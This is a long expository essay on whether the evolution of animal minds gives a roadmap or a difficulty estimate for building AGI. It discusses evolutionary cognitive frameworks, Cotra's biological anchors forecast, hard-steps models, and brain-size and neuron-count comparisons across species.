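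Simulating adds a model of what each action would lead to. If a rock falls across the usual route, a model-free learner may have to try the route and fail before its estimates change, whereas an animal that can simulate may reject the route as soon as it sees the rock. Bennett attributes this ability to the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which in his account learns to predict its own sensory input and can then generate imagined input. Mentalising applies simulation to the brain itself, with newer areas of the primate cortex modelling the older simulating system. This lets a primate work out that it will be hungry tomorrow although it isn't hungry now. Speakers need mentalising to judge what their listeners already know.

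The best reason to take the order seriously is that later steps depend on earlier ones. In Bennett's account, imagined experience is useful because the older reward system can learn from it as if it were real. A brain that could imagine but had no way to evaluate what it imagined would gain little.

Bennett describes the scheme as a useful approximation and deliberately follows only the lineage that led to humans. The claim that memory for past events emerged in early mammals doesn't imply that only mammals have it, because other lineages often evolved similar abilities independently. Bennett's later book, *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), uses the same five steps to assess AI.

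### Five architectures

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, are wary of histories based on abilities. If a new ability was useful when it arose, ordinary selection explains it and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it was useful only to distant descendants, it is a mystery why it evolved at all. They look instead at how information flows through a nervous system on its way from the senses to action, and find five architectures:

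- Decentralised systems, such as the nerve net of a hydra, link senses and muscles locally. They coordinate a body faster than chemicals can diffuse through it, and they support habituation and simple associations.
- Centralised systems, such as a flatworm's, send information mostly one way through a brain. This makes it possible to combine several senses, classify stimuli and generalise.
- Recurrent systems, such as an insect's, feed results back into earlier stages. Signals can persist, which allows working memory, selective attention and learning about events separated in time.
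- Laminated systems, found in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, run several recurrent systems in parallel. They can predict the consequences of actions over different timescales and shift a practised movement from one part of the brain to another.
- Reflective systems, found in humans, represent their own flow of control and change it to suit the task. This makes new mental procedures possible without any change in the brain's wiring, and language lets people pass such procedures on as instructions.

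Each change may have begun as a way to do the same thing with less energy. A recurrent network can pass a signal through one layer of neurons ten times, where a one-way network would need ten layers. This takes longer but saves the energy that the extra neurons would use. New abilities came later, once the new wiring had made them easier to evolve.

AI did not follow this order. Transformers, which replaced recurrent networks in most language work, pass each word fragment through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. Reasoning models have since regained a kind of loop by writing out intermediate steps and then reading them. A model that drafts a plan, criticises it and changes its approach also does something like reflection, though in text.

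The two sequences also disagree. Bennett dates simulation to early mammals, while Barron and colleagues say that insects make elementary predictions of what their actions will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave another list: Darwinian creatures, which adapt only by natural selection; Skinnerian ones, which learn by conditioning; Popperian ones, which test actions in an internal model; and Gregorian ones, which use language and culture. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* favours another framework, based on structural complexity. Barron and colleagues write that the older schemes do not map easily onto theirs. Nearly everyone puts simple learning early and language late, but that is too vague to be much use as a plan for building AI.

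### What the timeline measures

Brooks's argument treats time as a measure of difficulty, but for most of those 3.5 billion years there were no animals, and selection was shaping cells, photosynthesis and eventually multicellular bodies. The oldest firm traces of mobile bilaterians are only about 39 million years older than the first trilobites, which already had good compound eyes. The oldest undisputed primates lived 56 million years ago, so by this measure getting from primates to human reasoning took longer than getting from crawling animals to acute vision. Molecular clocks would make the early stage considerably longer, but even then the comparison does not clearly support Brooks.

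The time a trait takes to evolve also depends on how much it helps. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in a billion births, a million offspring are born in each generation, and the mutation gives its carriers an advantage s. Its chance of surviving the early generations, when few individuals carry it, is about 2s, so the average wait is 1/(2s × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹) generations. The same mutation would take 50,000 generations on average with a 1% advantage and 500,000 with a 0.1% advantage. Reasoning may have come late because its benefits rarely outweighed the energy that a large brain uses. Barron and colleagues point out that honeybees can navigate after a few short learning flights, and that a nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

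The stages may also not form a ladder. Living reptiles, birds and mammals are branches of one tree, and all of them have kept evolving. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean popularised the "triune brain", in which mammals added new layers to a reptilian core, but specialists abandoned this picture as they learned more about how vertebrate brains evolved. Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive", because later architectures depend on earlier ones without being better. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, place natural and artificial systems in spaces of possible kinds of cognition and find large empty regions, which they attribute partly to accidents of history. Engineers can try to build kinds of cognition that evolution did not happen to produce.

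A branching evolutionary tree can also support the argument. Vertebrates and cephalopods evolved laminated brains separately, so the development of this architecture from simpler recurrent ones is probably not an accident. But humans are the only example of reflection and language, which matter most for AGI.

### Testing machines as animals

In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and other neuroscientists and AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, revived the case for starting with animals. They proposed an embodied Turing test of whether an artificial animal can behave like a living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The group suggested working up to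 the embodied test in stages guided by evolutionary history, starting with movement towards food and away from threats.

Some early work has gone well. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a neural network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats had moved. The network's activity predicted activity in movement-related areas of the real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' movements did. But the network was copying recorded behaviour, and a full artificial rat would also have to decide what to do.

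Other researchers have given AI systems the tests that psychologists use on animals. The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 put simulated agents in an arena with food, walls, ramps and tunnels. Its 900 tests covered abilities such as taking a detour or remembering where food had disappeared from view, and even the best entries passed fewer than half. In a 2022 follow-up, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The agents did about as well as the children at basic navigation but much worse on detours and hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024 another team tested language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same arena. These models, which much stronger ones have since replaced, could complete some tasks without special training, but children still did better.

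Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that scores like these are easy to misread. In early experiments, dogs appeared unable to keep track of a hidden object because they were watching the container that the experimenter had used to move it. Language models have had a similar problem with long sums because they process numbers in chunks instead of single digits. Tests can also make a subject look more capable than it is. Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. An agent may fail a detour test because it is bad at controlling an unfamiliar simulated body, or pass because it has learned a shortcut that works only in that arena.

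### Mathematics before housework

AI has now become exceptionally good at mathematics, one of the most recent human abilities. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Within a few months, AIs solved dozens of these problems, either alone or by giving mathematicians a great deal of help. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, in November 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI release in October with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems that its model attempted. Only 78 of these were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

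Robots are still much less reliable at housework. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Other companies are more confident. Frandino (2026) describes one in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service. But Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that anyone can try.

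These results fit Moravec's paradox well but contradict Brooks's advice. Brooks expected reasoning to be simple once a system could move and sense its surroundings, yet AI reached research mathematics without first mastering movement or perception.

Brooks could reply that mathematics is a special case. He complained in 1990 that traditional AI demonstrated sophisticated reasoning only in "rather impoverished domains", and a proof, like a game of chess, contains no clutter or surprises. This was a good objection to programs that could only play chess, but it is weaker against language models, which can also write software and answer questions about everyday life.

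Evolutionary age may not be the best explanation of the pattern either. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) attributes it to the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between the conditions in which a system trains and those in which it has to work. Computers can check a program or a formal proof automatically, so training on these tasks closely resembles the actual work. Lee observes that AI has changed the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople much less than that of programmers and mathematicians. Law and architecture are recent human inventions too, so their evolutionary age doesn't explain the difference. Walking is ancient, yet one of Figure's robots learned to walk in simulation and then walked in the real world without further adjustment.

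Figure's household trials also suggest that data matter a great deal. Its model completed 56% of trials when trained with the company's recordings of human behaviour, but only 9% when trained without them.

### What language models borrowed

A defender of the evolutionary order can argue that language models didn't skip the early stages, because they learned from people who could already see, move, plan and understand one another. On this view, the models started from the results of evolution, much as a child learns algebra at school without having to reinvent it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, still thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

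The reply is probably right about where the models' knowledge came from, but accepting it means giving up the claim that engineers must follow the same order. If a machine can acquire the products of perception and social life second-hand, its builders can start near the end of the sequence and add the earlier parts later. Robot makers now do this. Figure's Helix system, announced in 2025, combined two networks. A large model already trained on images and text interpreted the scene and the request seven to nine times a second, while a much smaller network controlled the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The design resembles Brooks's layers, except that the engineers took the language part ready-made and then trained the system to move.

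The argument is defensible if it treats the evolutionary sequence as a checklist of abilities rather than a schedule for developing them. The checklist helps identify abilities that come so easily to people that they seldom write about them. Developers will probably need separate data and tests for these. Some of Bennett's dependencies also hold for machines, since a system can't plan by simulation without some model of what its actions do. But it can get that model from text, video, a programmer or its own experience, and nothing in the history of brains shows that it has to learn to steer first.

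## Evolution as evidence of how hard AGI is to build

Engineers may not need to repeat the order in which minds evolved, but they could still use the fact that minds evolved at all to judge their chances of building AGI. If a process without foresight produced general intelligence, people who can plan and measure should be able to produce it too. Moravec made this argument in 1976, citing flying animals and aircraft as the precedent.

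### The argument in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version in *The Singularity* (2010). Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution could do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the reasoning into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
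2. If it did, human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence, but many resist what it implies. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, criticises those who accept evolution but still treat "real" understanding or creativity as more than a physical process. Masley argues that if evolution was unguided, a blind process built all of human thought from physical parts, one small step at a time. This supports Chalmers's use of the word "mechanically" and means that a mind needs no ingredient that engineers could never obtain,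 though the parts might still be extremely hard to put together.

The inference that engineers can build AGI because evolution produced intelligence depends on how good engineers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who is optimistic enough about AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. The argument matters most to people with moderate confidence in engineers, who want to know whether the problem is manageable.

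Another version of the argument relies less on engineers' ingenuity. Engineers could run evolution on a computer, as the designers of Tierra and Avida did on a small scale. They would need enough computing power to repeat what natural selection did, which researchers can at least try to estimate.

### The evolution anchor

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. They started with the number of neurons alive at any time. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron in great detail would take up to about 10¹⁰ operations per second, and a crude model would take far fewer. The simulation would also have to run a billion times faster than real time. They concluded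 that it would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the crudest neuron model they mention gives about 10³⁴ by this calculation. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, another century would have multiplied that by about 10¹⁵, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of estimate into part of a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Cotra's evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons:

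10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. The estimate of 10⁴ operations per second is based on one well-studied species, which has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, today's seven or eight billion people do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But people have been this numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas very small animals have probably been extremely numerous throughout it. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and rounded down. A full billion years would give about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the disputes over when animals originated hardly affect the result. The number of animals and the computation per animal are much less certain.

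Cotra's lifetime anchor treats a person's upbringing as the training run instead. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. Cotra thought AI would need more. GPT-3 had already been trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and Google DeepMind's AlphaStar had practised the strategy game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Cotra therefore set the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and then raised it to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford smaller training runs and none had produced transformative AI.

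Developers rarely publish how much computation their largest training runs use. One of the highest estimates for a 2025 model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Computation for the largest runs has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training of GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
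| Training of Grok 4 (2025), estimated | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest training runs of 2026, extrapolated | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Cotra's median if the lifetime anchor is the right guide | 10²⁸ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The largest training runs have therefore used about two thousand times the raw lifetime figure. Models trained with ten or a hundred times that figure did not have general intelligence, so a human lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra's adjusted figure has held up better, since AI systems have become far more capable as training runs approached it. The evolution anchor is still about 50 trillion times larger than the largest runs. If the whole animal kingdom performs 10²⁵ operations per second, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP equals about 200 seconds of evolution.

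### What became of the forecast

Cotra combined six anchors into a weighted average. She gave most of the weight to three based on training a network somewhat larger than the human brain, with medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the evolution anchor received 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. Cotra then estimated when developers would be able to afford each amount of compute, and the resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

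Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that a machine would use computation so differently from a brain or natural selection that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec had used a similar method in the 1980s and expected human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky also thought researchers would find a new approach long before anybody could afford the computation in the larger anchors, so AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date.

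By 2026 the forecast looked about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attributes the error largely to underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, rather than to the anchors. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that apparent progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The methods behind the leading models became about three times as efficient each year, rather than improving by about 30%. Together with growing investment, this multiplied "effective" computation by 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra and a later version of the model had expected. When John Crox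 put the corrected growth rates into the later version, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

The evolution anchor shows the effect of this correction. Its 10⁴¹ FLOP is 10¹⁸ times the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. Training compute would take 32 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but only about 17 at 10.7-fold. Neither number is a forecast, because spending on training can't keep multiplying for that long. Better ways to train language models also wouldn't reduce the compute needed to simulate a billion years of worm evolution, so it is doubtful that algorithmic progress brings the evolution anchor closer as it does the others.

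Alexander found that removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a planning horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the lowest and highest anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast's track record therefore provides very little evidence for or against the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come sooner than the 2050s, but in Alexander's view no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had yet replaced deep learning.

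### Why success on Earth proves so little

The argument so far assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence if it ran again. An observation selection effect makes this hard to check, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence evolves on 100,000 of them if it is easy to evolve but on only one if it is hard. A visitor who landed on a random living planet and found a civilisation there would have excellent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because finding one would be 100,000 times more likely than if it were hard. The inhabitants' own existence seems to give them no evidence either way, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however many civilisations there are.

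Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants' reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers of some relevant kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the inhabitants should stay at even odds. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. The inhabitants should then put the odds that intelligence evolves easily at 100,000 to one, as the visitor does.

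Anyone who accepts self-indication can largely ignore the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a much more extreme case, in which intelligence arises on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the scientific evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. That is remarkable confidence to draw from one's own existence. Believers should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance at all that it does.

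However, self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years on their planet. If intelligence were very common, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Taken alone, these observations favour a middle case in which intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve and arises on many planets but not all.

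People who reject the self-indication assumption need evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom find it in features of the history of life that weren't necessary for observers to exist.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Every intelligent species must have had ancestors that evolved good memories and flexible learning. These abilities need not also have evolved in unrelated animals, so if they did, that is evidence that they are fairly easy to evolve. Echolocation, which humans manage without, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that, before looking at Earth, we think it equally likely that echolocation arises on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it here shifts the odds to 100 to one in favour of the second possibility, even under the self-sampling assumption.

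The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestor we share with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows deceive one another to protect their stores of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. They are weaker evidence than octopuses that intelligence can evolve independently, because the ancestor we share with them already had a mammal's brain.

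For Shulman and Bostrom, these cases count against any theory on which the extremely unlikely part was getting from the first nervous systems to complex learning and tool use. They see three ways in which luck could still have played a large part:

- Similar behaviour may hide different machinery, and octopus brains may be as much of a dead end for general intelligence as chess programs.
- All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, along with genes that later proved useful, such as those for the opsins in their eyes.
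- No other living species has reached the human level, so convergence says nothing about the last stretch.

Later research in biology has weakened some of these objections. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that birds and mammals build similar sensory circuits from cells that develop in different places and at different times, which suggests that capable brains evolved in more than one way. Some biologists also think comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals, which would mean neurons were not a one-time accident, but the question remains open.

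The lack of a second human-level species is also weaker evidence than it looks that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans fill the niche of dominant tool-user, and our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. If the first technological species usually prevents the rise of others, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily.

### Hard steps

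The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so intelligence took most of the available time to appear. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, rather than far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared early, so it is probably far longer, and planets like Earth usually become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

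Carter's model assumes that evolution had to complete several hard steps in order, each of which would take longer on average than a planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain an odd result of this model. Suppose someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. Among those people, a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time and we don't hear about them. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken the successful pickers perhaps a quarter of an hour.

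If each step has a small constant chance λ of happening per billion years, the chance that n steps happen in order by time t is about (λt)ⁿ/n!. Among planets that succeed before their time T runs out, the share that have succeeded by t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. The λ cancels out, so the timing tells us nothing about how hard the steps were, but it does say something about how many there were. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, the share is 0.8ⁿ:

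| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Our evolutionary history fits well with a handful of hard steps but not at all with a hundred. This rules out the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck continuously over billions of years.

The timing of the steps matters even more for AI. Engineers don't have to reinvent the cell, so an improbable origin of life or of complex cells would make intelligence rare in the universe without making AGI any harder to build. In the model, the earlier steps fall at random over the 4.4 billion years before the last one. With seven steps, an average of about 0.8 of the first six fall in the last 600 million years, when nervous systems evolved. The chance that any of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated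 from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that this recent period contained at most one hard step. But the model doesn't rule out a hard step in that period, and even a single step could be arbitrarily hard.

Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright rejected the starting point of this model in a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that complex life had to wait for Earth's surface to become suitable, for instance through rising oxygen, and then evolved roughly on schedule. Carter treated the pace of biology as unrelated to the lifetime of the planet, but if slow changes in the oceans and atmosphere set that pace, the two timescales are connected and the coincidence can be explained without luck. Mills and colleagues also question the usual evidence for hard steps, that certain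 innovations seem to have evolved only once. Other lineages may have evolved them and died out, or the first lineage to succeed may have kept others from doing so.

Their proposal helps the argument for AGI if it is right, because a lack of oxygen would not delay AI development as it would have delayed evolution. But it is still a hypothesis, and supporting it would take evidence that supposedly unique innovations were repeatable. Signs of life on other planets would also help. For now, the timing of our evolution is compatible with either a few extremely unlikely events or none.

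### Whether selection favoured general intelligence

Intelligence often doesn't help an animal reproduce. A large brain uses a lot of energy and matures slowly, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom use this to explain why evolution is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection is driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer who selected directly for problem-solving could avoid this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

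In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz goes further and doubts whether general intelligence is a successful biological strategy at all. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for billions. A 2016 study found that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer offspring and raise them more slowly. The known survivors of mass extinctions tended to be small animals with broad diets, and mammals' brains grew mainly after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years and have acquired more ways to destroy themselves than any other species, which Klotz calls an existential risk paradox.

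Some of these comparisons are uneven. Horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. The primate lineage has lasted at least 56 million years. Klotz also finds it significant that studies of mass extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive, but a study that did not measure brain size can't show that it made no difference. His more modest conclusion, that 300,000 years is too short to judge, is much easier to accept.

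If anything, this slightly strengthens the case that AGI is feasible. Evolution produced general intelligence while mostly selecting for other things, so it was a poor search for it, and engineers should be able to improve on it. Klotz disputes the assumption that general intelligence must be worth building because it served humans so well. He argues that even an AGI that shared our values would pose the same danger, because the power to change the world tends to exceed the ability to predict the results. This claim concerns what happens after AGI exists, and it rests mainly on the human case, where the outcome is still unknown.

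### How firm the upper limit is

Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that transformative AI could be trained with 2020 methods using no more computation than evolution used. One reason was that AI had already done a lot with very little computation. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in a second, so if machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

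The limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is uncertain because the calculation omits several factors. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the main criticisms, several of which would raise the estimate. Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra counted only the neurons, although evolution tested animals in a detailed physical world that would also have to be simulated. Estimates for simulating the whole Earth range from 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on thermodynamics, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating every molecule. Ege Erdil multiplied the estimate by up to a million to account for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky and would take many attempts to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the computation needed to simulate the environment, and thought a faithful copy of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. A simpler world designed to reward reasoning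 might work better and need much less computation, but as the experiments with digital organisms showed, nobody yet knows how to design one.

A more basic criticism, made in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, is that we don't know how to specify a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Evolution had such a space, made up of genomes and the chemistry that turns them into bodies and brains. If engineers search a space that contains no general intelligence, neither 10⁴¹ nor 10⁶⁰ operations will find one. Transformers trained on text now look much more promising as a place to search than they did when Cotra wrote, because they have produced systems that prove major open theorems.

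Evolution therefore gives good evidence that a physical process can produce general intelligence, and weaker evidence for a very high upper limit on the computation required. It gives no lower limit, and neither does the lifetime anchor, because a brain's learning depends on what evolution had already built into it. A machine might learn more efficiently than a brain or much less efficiently. Evolution also gives no date for AGI's arrival, because that depends on how far below the upper limit engineers can get, and the only way to find out has been to build the systems.

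## Brain size and model size

AI developers have made their systems more capable partly by making them much bigger. Humans have unusually large brains and are unusually intelligent, which seems to support this approach. But using this as evidence requires a measure of brain size that tracks intelligence across species, and the obvious measures do not.

### Brains and bodies

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so mass alone can't explain human intelligence. The brain's share of body mass doesn't work either, because shrews beat us. Biologists therefore turned to allometry, the study of how the proportions of organisms change with their size. Among mammals, brain mass roughly follows a power law:

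brain mass = a × body mass^b

The constant a differs between groups of animals, and the exponent b determines how steeply brain mass rises with body mass. Most estimates of b for mammals are between 2/3 and 3/4. If b is 2/3, a species eight times as heavy as another has a brain only four times as heavy. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line with slope b.

The encephalisation quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison introduced in 1973, is a species' brain mass divided by the mass that this line predicts. Jerison's prediction for mammals, in grams, was 0.12 × body mass^(2/3). Typical figures give the following results:

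| Species | Body | Brain | Predicted brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 390 g | 152 g | 2.6 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 3,500 g | 1.3 |

According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the usual justification for EQ is that a larger body takes more brain tissue to control, so only the surplus is free for thinking. Scott Alexander doubts this in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, because an elephant has the same number of limbs as a mouse and moves them in much the same way. EQ also ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, which are better at solving unfamiliar problems. If a person's weight rose from 65 to 130 kg, their EQ would fall from 7.0 to 4.4, but they would be no less intelligent.

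### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed comparing numbers of neurons instead. Neurons are hard to count because their density varies within a brain, so a few thin slices can give a misleading count. With Roberto Lent, she developed a method called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* explains that researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei intact. They collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid and shake it until they are evenly spread. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how a fluorescent dye makes the nuclei visible for counting under a microscope, and a marker called NeuN identifies those from neurons. If a litre of the liquid has 20 million nuclei per millilitre and half carry the marker, the tissue contained 10 billion neurons.

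Neuroscientists used to say that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and at least ten times as many supporting cells. A newer counting method gave 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger. In primates, it is only about 11 times as heavy, so a large primate brain has far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same mass would.

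Human brains have about the mass expected of a primate brain with as many neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, they stand out for their total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses around 20% of the body's energy. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors had enough energy for the extra neurons because cooking let them get more from their food.

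These results suggest that evolution reached human intelligence by adding more of the same cells, which fits the view that scale is enough. But the proportions of the brain may have changed too. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's group disputed this in 2016, reporting that the region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. Even if they are right, the neurons could be connected differently in humans, which cell counts can't show.

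### Elephants, whales and birds

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human total. However, 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex. The researchers concluded that humans are more intelligent than elephants because they have more cortical neurons.

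Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognitive ability, and by that measure elephants should be well ahead of humans. The elephant cerebellum may be a special case. It has about 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, whereas the usual ratio in mammals is about four to one, and the extra neurons may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. But the cerebellum also contributes to thought, and researchers excluded its neurons from the comparison only after counting them, which weakens the case for comparing cortical neurons alone.

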